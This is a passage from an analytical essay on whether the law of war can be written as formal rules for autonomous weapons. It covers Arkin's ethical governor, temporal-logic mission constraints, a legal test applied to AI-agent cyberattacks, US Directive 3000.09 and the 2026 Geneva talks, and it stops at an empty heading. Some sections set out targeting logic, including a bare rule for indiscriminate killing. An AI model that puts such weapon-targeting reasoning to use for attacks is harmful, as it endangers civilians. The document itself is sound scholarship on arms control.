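The objection is also weaker for some targets than for others. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, defends autonomous weapons and sees no reason in principle why they couldn't comply with the law. Yet he thought it was relatively feasible to build weapons that identify tanks or submarines, but would be "very difficult for some time" to build ones that sort individual people into combatants and non-combatants. The predicates may therefore be good enough for the logic to be useful in a governor on a submarine hunter. The guard post is more difficult because the weapon there has to classify people.

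Arkin also designed a part that responds to mistakes after they happen. It keeps a number that he called guilt, which grows with, for example, the count of civilians killed, and grows more slowly on missions of high military necessity. Once the number passes a limit, the robot may no longer use lethal force:

if *V*<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub>, then *P*<sub>permitted</sub> = ∅

Sharkey and Suchman compare this to a thermostat and would rather call it a "weapons disabler". The robot relies on people to report that a violation has occurred, so the key predicate here also comes from outside the system. A mechanism that disarms a gun after it has shot a farmer is still worth having, since it may prevent the gun from shooting another.

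### If in doubt, don't fire

A defender of constraints can reply that the governor doesn't need to know everything, provided that ignorance always counts against firing. This requires a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. The test becomes:

permit(*ρ*, *s*) ↔ (every *c* in *C*<sub>F</sub> is known to be false) and (at least one *c* in *C*<sub>O</sub> is known to be true)

Under the first version, the rule about cultural property stops a shot only if something reports a landmark. If the map leaves out a chapel and the program treats a missing report as "false", the shot goes ahead. Under the strict version, somebody or something must first establish that there is no landmark nearby. The strict version also makes the deserter safer, because a gun that can't detect surrender can never establish that a man isn't surrendering, and so can never fire at anyone.

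That last consequence shows what caution costs. Suppose engineers add the missing detectors, and that before firing the gun must establish five things: the person is a combatant, he isn't surrendering, he isn't badly wounded, no civilian is in the line of fire, and no protected building stands behind him. If the sensors can settle each point in 80 per cent of real attacks, and the five are independent, they settle all of them in

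0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33

of real attacks. The gun stays silent in the other two thirds. To respond to nine attacks in ten, it would have to settle each point about 98 per cent of the time. In practice the five wouldn't be independent, because dusk or smoke spoils all of them at once. The gun might do quite well at noon and almost nothing at nightfall, and an enemy who noticed this would attack at nightfall.

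Where a gun only supplements sentries, an army could accept that it won't fire in unknown cases. The gun could pass every such case to its crew, although in those cases it would no longer be acting autonomously. If the gun is the only defence, the commander will be tempted to lower the threshold for firing. Arkin's design lets planners set this threshold for each mission, so the protection depends on their not lowering it.

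The strict rule also works only when the perception software registers a doubt. The farmer whose hoe looked like a rifle scored 0.95, so the governor treats nothing about him as unknown, and the gun fires under either version. "If in doubt, don't fire" therefore protects civilians to the extent that *λ* is calibrated, meaning that about 95 in 100 people scored at 0.95 really are combatants. Whether anyone can produce calibrated scores from sensor data is a question about situation assessment, and it can't be settled by writing constraints.

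### Asking less of the machine

Some later designs keep the idea of constraints but drop the problematic predicates. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018), by Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes one in which a mission is written as a chart of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, and the chart gives the next step for each outcome. An exception means that the robot can't continue without breaking a constraint. Because the chart is finite, a program can trace every path through it before the mission begins.

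For the guard post, the goals might be to watch, challenge, ask the crew and fire. Two constraints on the chart could then be:

□(fire → approved)

□(challenge → ◇<sub>[0,30]</sub>(halted or crewAlerted))

The notation is temporal logic, in which □ means "at every moment" and ◇<sub>[0,30]</sub> means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds". The first line means that the gun fires only with a person's approval. The second means that within 30 seconds of every challenge, either the stranger has stopped or the gun has alerted the crew. The system can measure everything in both lines, neither of which contains "combatant" or "surrendering", so a proof would be as reliable as the one about the firing arc.

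The Naval Postgraduate School group designed its method to leave the difficult part to humans, who make the ambiguous decisions and hold the authority to use lethal force. Its demonstrations were simulated sample missions, such as a search for a sailor who has fallen overboard. They support the claim that people can write a mission's limits in a form that a machine can check. They can't show that an autonomous weapon's behaviour can be specified, because a weapon that needs human approval for every shot isn't autonomous.

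In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), the Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz argued that a weapon need not work out who is a legitimate target. It could attack what its operators had sent it to attack, and would need to recognise only a short list of protected things, such as a red cross or a person surrendering, in order to call the attack off.

This proposal is attractive because even a mediocre red-cross detector makes the weapon safer, unless commanders start to take less care because they expect the missile to correct them. If a missile recognises seven in ten of the red crosses it encounters, it abandons seven of every ten attacks that would have hit an ambulance, and the other three proceed as they would have without the detector. An enemy could paint red crosses on his trucks, but that is a war crime, and the attacker would lose a target without any civilians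 being killed.

The list works because the things on it have visible signs. States agreed on the red cross so that strangers could recognise it at a distance, and raised hands similarly signal surrender. Most civilians, such as farmers, have no such sign and would gain nothing from the detector. The proposal therefore suits weapons whose target a human has already chosen, but does little for a gun that must decide whether to fire at whoever approaches. It is also an argument for building a detector, and includes no trials of one.

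The ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) at DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA presents this as work on testing, not weapons development. In the guard post example, a column of uniformed soldiers attacking at noon would presumably score as easy and a lone figure at dusk as hard.

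A reliable scale would let a commander authorise the gun for easy conditions and switch it off for hard ones. But he would have to know in advance which conditions were coming, or else the gun would need situation assessment to detect when an easy scenario had turned into a hard one, for example because a family had started down the path behind the soldiers.

The newest proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026), sets out an architecture in which a register ties every AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. Machine-readable clauses travel with the system, and software evaluates them each time the system acts. A clause can bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment, so a change in the law would take effect without anyone rewriting the system's code. The proposal is mostly about commerce, but its definition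 of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons, and it treats a military mission plan as a machine-readable instrument. Rules of engagement would be natural clauses in such a plan.

Arkin's governor also loads its rules separately for each mission, so Blycha and colleagues mainly add the link to current law and a record of whose authority the machine acted on. Both would help an investigator after a bad shooting, but they wouldn't help the gun determine whether the man on the path is surrendering. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their architecture and its empirical validation among the open questions, so for now it remains a design.

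### What happens when people turn rules into code

All these designs assume that someone can faithfully translate a legal text into logic. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reviews engineers' attempts to do this with rules much simpler than the law of war.

One team wanted to prove that the control system of an unmanned aircraft follows Britain's Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words. It formalised three passages. One of them says that two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right, which in temporal logic is roughly

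□(headOn and danger → turnRight)

The passage is about as clear as regulations get, but formalising it still required someone to decide what counts as danger. Sogokon and colleagues judge that formalising the entire document would not be feasible in practice.

Road traffic law raises the same issue. A German rule says that a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone behind. The researchers who formalised it had to define "endangered" precisely, a step they called concretisation. Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, did the same for the "reasonable care" that drivers owe one another, partly by defining a minimum safe distance between cars. Mobileye's rules were precise, but people disagreed about whether they captured the law's purpose. Critics said the rules ensure that a car isn't to blame for an accident, which is different from avoiding the accident.

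These translations work as well as they do because danger on a road depends mostly on positions and speeds, which sensors can measure. Replacing "endangered" with a distance loses some of the meaning, but not much. No similar quantity can replace "combatant" or the "reasonable military commander" by whom lawyers judge proportionality. Some aviation requirements similarly refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and Sogokon and colleagues say that specifications of this kind can't at present be formalised.

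Even a rule with a number in it leaves a lot for the programmer to decide. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues showed this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), an experiment on speed limits. They recorded a car's speed with a sensor during a commute of about an hour, and gave the recording and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

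The programmers had the same facts and the same law, but they differed on questions the law doesn't explicitly answer, such as whether to allow a small margin over the speed limit and whether ten minutes of continuous speeding is one offence or hundreds. The researchers had told some of them to apply the letter of the law and others its intent. A third group received a written specification that a lawyer had reviewed, and the results within this group varied less but still varied.

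The experiment is good evidence that programmers without legal training will write different laws into their code while believing that they are writing the same one. It is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, because the specification helped, and an army would presumably employ lawyers and test the result. But speed was an easy case, because everyone agreed on how fast the car was going. Programmers of an autonomous weapon would have the same disagreements about how to count and where to allow a margin, and they would also have to deal with uncertain facts.

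In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler argue for the more ambitious claim that some of these decisions are beyond any program. They start from the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. They then construct a variant of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom to save from a runaway tram. A robot has two options, and one is clearly better morally, but which one it is depends on a question equivalent to the halting problem. So no algorithm can make the right choice in every version of the situation. They admit that the situation is artificial.

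The proof validly refutes the claim that a program could make the right moral choice in every conceivable case. But it doesn't apply to the guard post, for three reasons.

Only infinite families of questions can be undecidable. For any single question with two possible answers, a correct program exists, since either "always choose left" or "always choose right" is correct, though we may not know which.

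A real weapon also faces only finitely many inputs. Suppose the gun has to decide from a single picture of a million pixels, each with 256 possible values. There are 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> such pictures, a number with about 2.4 million digits. In principle a table could list the right answer for every picture, if the picture determines the answer, and looking up an entry in a finite table is computable. Nobody could write out that table, because it would be too large and we don't know all the right answers, but neither obstacle comes from the halting problem.

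Finally, the gun's decision has a deadline. Whether a program *eventually* stops is undecidable, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a thousand steps by running it for that long. If the governor hasn't established by the deadline that a shot is permitted, it can hold fire. Holding fire may be the wrong decision, as it was in the calculation above, but it is always possible. A human in the robot's position couldn't solve the halting problem either, so its undecidability is no reason to hand the decision to a person.

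### A legal test that fails on its own terms

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the legal text itself, rather than in its translation or in the facts. The predicate "fighting-civilian" in the guard-post rule stands for a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a test for this in 2009, and *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) examines how well that test works for AI.

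The test looks like a programmer's dream. An act counts as direct participation if and only if it meets three conditions:

directPart(*a*) ↔ harm(*a*) and directCause(*a*) and nexus(*a*)

The act must be likely to hurt a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly. And its purpose must be to support one side against another. The second condition has its own definition, with two alternatives:

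directCause(*a*) ↔ oneStep(*a*) or integralPart(*a*)

The act either causes the harm "in one causal step" or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does. Under the second alternative, when a group carries out a drone strike, the person who marks the target and the person who relays the orders take a direct part along with the person who fires.

The test gives definite answers in some awkward cases. A villager who plants a roadside bomb is participating directly, while one who assembled its components isn't, even though the bomb couldn't have exploded without him. A lookout at an ambush is participating directly, although the ambush might have succeeded without him. Delay doesn't matter, so someone who lays a mine counts even if it explodes a month later. The gun at the post couldn't detect most of these facts, but a lawyer who knew them could apply the test.

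Saito and colleagues apply the test to three civilian hackers, assuming in each case that the first and third conditions hold. The first hacker asks a language model to help write an attack program, then launches the attack himself. The second uses an AI agent that proposes each step of a break-in and waits for his approval. These two hackers cause the harm directly. The third gives a broad goal to a group of AI agents and leaves, and the agents find the weaknesses, divide up the work and carry out the attack without him.

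His act doesn't cause the harm in one step, because the agents made a chain of decisions after he had gone. It also isn't an integral part of a joint operation as the test defines it, because the test presupposes other *people* whose acts can be classified, and there are none. Both alternatives are false, so under the formula he took no direct part in hostilities. That places him with the scientists and weapons workers who only build up a side's capacity to fight, although he started the attack. The law also withdraws a civilian's protection only "for such time as" he participates, so if no act of participation can be found, there is no period in which he loses it.

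A critic could say that the third hacker has just laid a clever mine. Saito and colleagues answer that whoever lays a mine has fixed the decisions that matter in the device, whereas the hacker fixed a goal and the agents generated the decisions. It's debatable whether that difference should protect him. A court could consider what the rule is for and extend its wording to cover him, but a program that had the 2009 test as a constraint would return "not participating" for him every time.

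For a weapon, at least, this error tends to result in holding fire. Suppose a villager tells a swarm of drones to attack army posts in the valley and then walks home past the gun. If the gun applied the test as written, it would let him pass, and the soldiers would have to deal with the drones.

Lawyers could repair the test by adding a clause about people who launch autonomous systems. Saito and colleagues suggest that such a clause would have to measure how much of the decision-making the person had fixed at launch, and they sort AI-assisted operations into five levels on that basis. They looked for existing technical AI governance tools that record this property and found none.

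## The view that a weapon need not understand the situation

A landmine meets its specification by detecting only the load on a plate. Military lawyers and planners think that far more capable weapons could also work without understanding the situation, because a commander can assess it before launch. They conclude that armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully. Many of the researchers behind the open letters agree that a weapon need not understand the situation, but they conclude that states should ban such weapons, because a user who ignores the law can do without that understanding altogether.

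### The commander assesses, the weapon matches

Sharkey and Suchman complained that the Harpy, the Israeli munition that homes in on radars, can't check whether a radar stands on a hospital roof. A planner would answer that the commander has to check this before launching anything.

Suppose that she wants to destroy the radars of an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles in a desert valley. Her staff have listened to these radars for weeks and know that no civilian radar in the region sends out similar pulses. Recent photographs show no hospital and no houses. She orders a munition to search the valley, *A*, from time *t*<sub>0</sub> to time *t*<sub>1</sub>, and gives it as its target profile the set *S* of signals that the enemy's radars emit. The specification is then:

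attack *x* at *t* → signal(*x*, *t*) ∈ *S* and position(*x*) ∈ *A* and *t*<sub>0</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>1</sub>

A receiver measures the signal, a navigation unit the position and a clock the time, so an engineer can verify the program in the same way as the firing arc at the guard post. The legal judgement is in a separate statement:

for every *x* in *A* and every *t* from *t*<sub>0</sub> to *t*<sub>1</sub>: signal(*x*, *t*) ∈ *S* → lawfulTarget(*x*, *t*)

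The commander has to believe this second statement, on good evidence, when she launches the weapon. It isn't part of the weapon's program. Since "lawfulTarget" covers proportionality as well as distinction, she must also have reason to think that the attack won't kill an excessive number of people near the radars. Arkin's kill zones relied on a similar statement, which treated anyone in a certain location as a combatant. Requiring a radar signal as well is much safer, because villagers who enter the valley don't emit radar pulses.

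A warship's close-in defence gun works on the same principle at much shorter range. The American radar-guided Phalanx can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Its computer checks whether a radar contact is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It doesn't establish what the contact is or who sent it. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, which leaves a crew little time to assess it. The computer's checks are usually enough because few other things fly fast and low towards a warship. The captain also decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and would not do so while the ship's own helicopter was coming in to land.

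Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer who taught at the Naval War College, gave the legal argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He separates whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether somebody has used it unlawfully. On his account, even a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers is not unlawful in itself, because some battlefields, such as a remote desert or a stretch of ocean far from the shipping lanes, have no civilians. Sending the same weapon into a town would be unlawful, and the fault would lie with whoever sent it.

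This partly answers Ganascia and his colleagues, who thought that a weapon would need a formal description of every state of its environment that mattered. The planners instead choose an environment in which very few states matter. A person still has to assess the situation, but nobody has to write that assessment in mathematics. People can therefore formally specify the behaviour of an autonomous weapon where a commander can vouch for everything that fits the profile. The approach helps much less at the guard post, where farmers and infantrymen come down the same path and look alike to the sensors.

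### What the American directive requires

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, makes the planners' approach official procedure. Its 2023 text requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

Developers must show through testing that the weapon will function as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The tests must also give confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

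Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The directive exempts several kinds, including guns like the Phalanx when an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed ship or base against objects such as missiles. The gun at the guard post would need approval because it fires at people, but the directive doesn't forbid it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

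One definition in the directive shows how much the approach depends on the weapon's surroundings. A homing missile counts as only "semi-autonomous" if an operator has selected its target, or a specific group of targets, and the crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to find nothing else when it switches on. If the same missile searches a wide area for anything that fits its profile, it is autonomous. The hardware and software may be identical in both cases, but in the first the operator knew more about what the seeker would find.

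### When the assessment goes out of date

The planners' approach is most vulnerable to changes after launch. At noon the commander of the guard post may know that the army has cleared the village and that no civilian has any reason to be on the path. She sets the gun to fire at any warm, upright shape within 200 metres. By dusk some families have come back for their animals. The program still meets its specification, but the statement that justified it is now false, and the gun cannot detect this.

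Something similar happened in February 1991, during a missile attack in the Persian Gulf. The battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metallised material that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff, hitting the *Missouri* with several rounds. The chaff fitted the profile well enough, and it had not been there when the crew set the gun.

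How much this matters depends on how long the weapon searches. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012, compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM is in the air for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy for about two and a half hours. Suppose that changes serious enough to falsify the commander's statement occur at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that her statement still holds *t* hours after launch is then

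P(still true) = e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>

The chance that something has changed by the end of the flight is below 1 per cent for the HARM and about 22 per cent for the Harpy. The rate is invented, but the ratio between the two chances would be similar for any low rate. The area searched also matters. If stray objects that fit the profile turn up at a steady rate per square kilometre, doubling both the radius and the duration of the search multiplies their expected number by eight.

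Some kinds of target also change legal status more readily than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out its position before the final round of talks in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which gives the example of a civilian bus. While the bus carries soldiers, it may be a lawful target because of its *use*. If it has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes, the attack hits a protected object. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their *nature*, and are far less likely to have become civilian objects in the meantime. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

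This restriction picks out profiles for which the conclusion of the commander's statement tends to stay true. It works better for distinction than for proportionality. A tank is still a military target when a column of refugees starts to pass it, but an attack that would have been lawful an hour earlier may now kill thirty people and be disproportionate.

The ICRC wants a complete ban on weapons that target people, worded to cover any weapon whose target profile represents one or more persons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon could unlawfully attack civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It could also violate the prohibition on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.

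Schmitt's empty desert doesn't fully answer this. Suppose the only people within fifty kilometres are enemy infantrymen, so that everyone who fits the profile is a lawful target when the gun opens fire. After the first burst, some are lying wounded and others have their hands up, but they may still fit the profile as warm shapes of the right size. The shooting has made the commander's statement false. Disabling a tank raises the same problem for its crew, though a profile that represents tanks at least doesn't match the men who climb out.

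### The planners' replies

States discussed these objections in Geneva in early September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records several replies.

Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. The British delegate likewise pointed to Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which refers to *expected* effects and *anticipated* advantage. A commander whose careful assessment turns out to be wrong has not necessarily broken the law.

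That seems right but incomplete. The same article also obliges an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If the munition is out of contact, nobody can cancel the attack, and the munition itself cannot recognise that the target is not military. A searching munition may strike two hours after launch, at a point nobody chose. A planner could reply that nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a couple of minutes, where somebody aimed it.

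Some states wanted a person to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Singapore objected that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The objection is strong for the ship's gun, whose crew could not usefully intervene in a five-second engagement. It is weaker for a munition that circles for hours, because its operators have time to look again if they have a link to it.

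The planners can also accept the objection and shorten the window. If the commander can vouch for the valley for twenty minutes, she can set *t*<sub>1</sub> twenty minutes after *t*<sub>0</sub>. This reply is good in principle, and the dispute is then about how long the window can be. But armies value a munition that can wait for a radar operator to switch on, and twenty minutes may not be long enough. The gun at the guard post covers a small area but stands there for months, so its commander would have to renew her judgement whenever a shepherd or a patrol might have changed the facts.

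Limiting the number of attacks reduces the harm if the commander's statement is false, though it doesn't keep the statement true. A gun that must stop for a human check after one engagement can make one mistake about the returning families, rather than repeating it with all of them. Scharre similarly assesses the risk of autonomous weapons by how much damage one could do before a person can correct it.

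The ICRC and the planners disagree less than the demand for a ban suggests. The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It said the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. This position doesn't require the machine to understand the situation. The remaining dispute is about how far ahead, and over how large an area, a person's understanding is good enough.

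### Weapons for people who ignore the law

The researchers who support the open letters worry about users who would not make the commander's statement at all. The 2015 letter lists assassination, the subduing of populations and the selective killing of an ethnic group among the tasks for which autonomous weapons would be suited. For some of these purposes, the rule for firing could be as short as

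fire at *x*(*t*) → person(*x*, *t*) and position(*x*) ∈ *A*

This line has no predicate for combatants, surrender or anyone's intentions. For an attacker who wants to kill whoever is in a market square, it supplies the criteria that Ganascia and his co-authors found missing from the open letter.

The attacker can also tolerate many more errors than a responsible army can. Suppose one in five of the objects that a detector marks as people is something else. No responsible army could field that detector, but an attacker trying to terrorise a town would waste some ammunition and still succeed.

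Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, argued in *Take a Stand on AI Weapons* (2015) that range, speed and payload would limit autonomous weapons more than shortcomings in the AI controlling them. He has also stressed scale, since a group with ten pilots can fly only ten piloted drones, while the number of pilotless drones it can fly depends mainly on money. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, includes among the likely customers a terrorist who wants to kill a politician and needs only to load a photograph and an address into a cheap drone.

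On this argument, autonomous weapons can be used without the missing formalism, but not lawfully. The letter's wording is consistent with this, since it called deployment feasible "practically if not legally". The argument also reconciles two claims in the campaign against these weapons that seem to conflict. ICRAC's 2013 call stressed that robots could not identify targets accurately, and the 2015 letter said that autonomous weapons were only years away. Both can be true if those weapons will be inaccurate.

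The argument is strongest for indiscriminate killing, where the attacker doesn't need to distinguish between people. Killing a named person requires recognising a face, which is a narrow task with a clear right answer. Selecting an ethnic group is harder than the letter and Tegmark suggest, because a camera can register skin colour or clothing but often not membership of a group. The attacker would have the same problem that armies have with fighters in plain clothes, and unless he had separated his own people beforehand, he would have to accept killing some of them. An army that ignores the law also still needs to distinguish its own soldiers from its targets, though it can do this crudely by keeping them out of *A*.

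A sceptic could also doubt that a treaty would restrain the people in these examples, who by assumption ignore the law. The signatories answer that a treaty would restrict supply. A terrorist is unlikely to design an armed drone from scratch, but could buy or steal one if arms companies made them by the million. The 2015 letter predicted that mass-produced weapons would reach the black market, and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as bans that most scientists support. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because nerve gas has few civilian uses, while the cameras, motors and software of a small drone are widely sold. A ban would probably limit the number and quality of such weapons, but not keep all of them out of criminal hands.

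The ICRC makes a version of this argument too. It warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse weapons built to target people, and that police forces may adopt them, although human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort. Showing that a careful commander would use such a weapon lawfully doesn't answer this worry, which is about who else might get the weapon and how they might use it.

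### What states agreed in 2026

The UN expert group officially adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026, but the chair proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (2026) dated the agreement to the Saturday. The report contains elements for a possible instrument, without deciding what kind of instrument it should be, and none of it is binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text only reflects obligations that a state already has.

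The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the following week that the adopted elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and that they set out measures for exercising both. He added that people must be able to understand how the weapons are used and what effects to anticipate in different circumstances. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparations for the November conference.

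The order of the words had been disputed. The GGE on LAWS had written "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its December 2025 draft. Israel objected that this phrase could lead people to think that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, and welcomed the change to "control and human judgment". In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its operating parameters, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. Türkiye also said on the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, that the text does not require constant direct control. On these readings, the wording is compatible with the planners' approach.

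On target profiles, the elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. Before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that this paragraph covers any weapon *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, whatever it was designed for. It covers a weapon that picks objects from a class of targets people have given it, but not one used against a specific group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The elements therefore cover a munition that searches a valley for any radar of a certain type, but not a missile sent against three tanks that an officer has picked out.

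This boundary resembles the American directive's line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Ireland thought it left a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a specific target gets worse the longer and farther the weapon travels. According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, Ireland, New Zealand and others supported a Brazilian amendment on this point. Panama described the amendment as a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", so that a human would have to choose each target, not just the group. The chair kept his own word order and relied on the recorded explanation.

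The December 2025 draft had set out limits of time and area in more detail. It advised states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out by itself, and to confine it to a defined perimeter. It also called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism for the weapon to disable itself. It gave no figures for any of these measures. During the final session, the ICRC noted that the text still set no maximum area or duration, and that some measures required only that a user be able to impose a limit, not that the user impose one. The ICRC asked states to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature and the reference to the number of engagements, both of which had been dropped.

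Other provisions were removed in the last two days. On 3 September the chair cut a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. The December draft had asked states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. This was probably the most relevant paragraph in the text for anyone who shares the signatories' concern about supply. According to the United Nations transcript, he cut it because some states would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The following week, Austria complained in the United Nations transcript of the conference preparations that important paragraphs had gone and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last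 hours.

The report then went to the treaty's review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia had said in September that existing law was sufficient and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

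The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. A News reported that the group is due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or take another legal form. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, but the weapons treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a binding instrument.

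## Whether a situation can be assessed by formula

A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic has to assess the situation only for the next few minutes. An air-defence battery on land may operate for weeks in airspace shared by friendly aircraft, airliners and enemy missiles. No commander could assess weeks of that traffic in advance, so engineers have spent decades writing software to do parts of the assessment. Only some of those parts were easy to express mathematically.

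### Objects, situations and threats

Data fusion is the engineering term for combining the reports of several sensors. In the late 1980s the Joint Directors of Laboratories, an American military research body, divided the work into levels, and their model became standard. In the original version, as GlobalSpec's *Smart Technologies* summarises it, level 1 refines the estimates of each object's position and identity, level 2 assesses the military situation, and level 3 assesses the threat. (Level 4 keeps improving the results.) Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* gives understanding a scene and working out how an enemy force is organised as examples of level 2 tasks. Level 3 is now called "impact assessment", a broader term.

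Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, described situation awareness in people in a similar way. A person perceives the things around them, comprehends what those things mean together, and projects what will happen next. Her model is about what someone knows at a given moment, while the data-fusion levels are jobs for software, so the two match only loosely. At the guard post they would line up like this:

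| Data fusion | Endsley | The figure on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: objects | Perceiving | A person 150 metres away, walking, with a long object |
| Level 2: situations | Comprehending | A farmer coming home from the fields at harvest time |
| Level 3: threats | Projecting | He will pass the post in about two minutes and go on to the village |

The mathematics of position is the most mature part. Rudolf Kalman published the standard method in 1960, and its simplest case fits on a line. Suppose that a battery's software predicts from earlier readings that an aircraft is now 15,000 metres away, with a typical error of 40 metres. The radar then measures 14,940 metres, with a typical error of 30. The new estimate is

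15,000 + *g* × (14,940 − 15,000), where *g* = 40² / (40² + 30²) = 0.64

which comes to about 14,962 metres. The typical error falls to 24 metres, less than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, that neither source is biased and that someone has estimated the sizes of the errors correctly. An engineer can check all this by flying an aircraft whose true position she knows.

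Identity is already harder, even at level 1. When two aircraft cross, the software has to decide which new reading belongs to which of them, and a swap attaches one aircraft's history to the other. (A mix-up over track numbers may have helped to mislead the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.)

Level 2 is about relations between objects, some of which are also easy to define. For example, a definition might count two aircraft as flying together if they have stayed within two kilometres of each other for ten minutes. But it wouldn't distinguish between one escorting the other, one intercepting the other, and both merely going to the same airport.

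Civilian engineers have the same problem with small drones. Ren (2026), in *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security*, a review of ways to protect low-altitude airspace, considers position and velocity far from sufficient for classifying threats. They don't separate an approved flight from one that the pilot forgot to report, or from a deliberate intrusion. Ren proposes checking each drone's behaviour against its claimed identity. If a drone broadcasts that it is a certain delivery drone, it should be flying a continuous path from the warehouse to the customer, at that model's cruising speed, and its radio transmitter should be where its broadcast places it:

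| measured position(*x*) − broadcast position(*x*) | ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the permitted error. This is a precise rule about a situation, and it would catch a crude impostor. But a breach establishes only that something doesn't fit. A drone that leaves its route may have a hijacker, or there may be a crane in the way. To choose between such explanations, the software needs a list of them and some idea of how likely each is.

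### How software ranks threats

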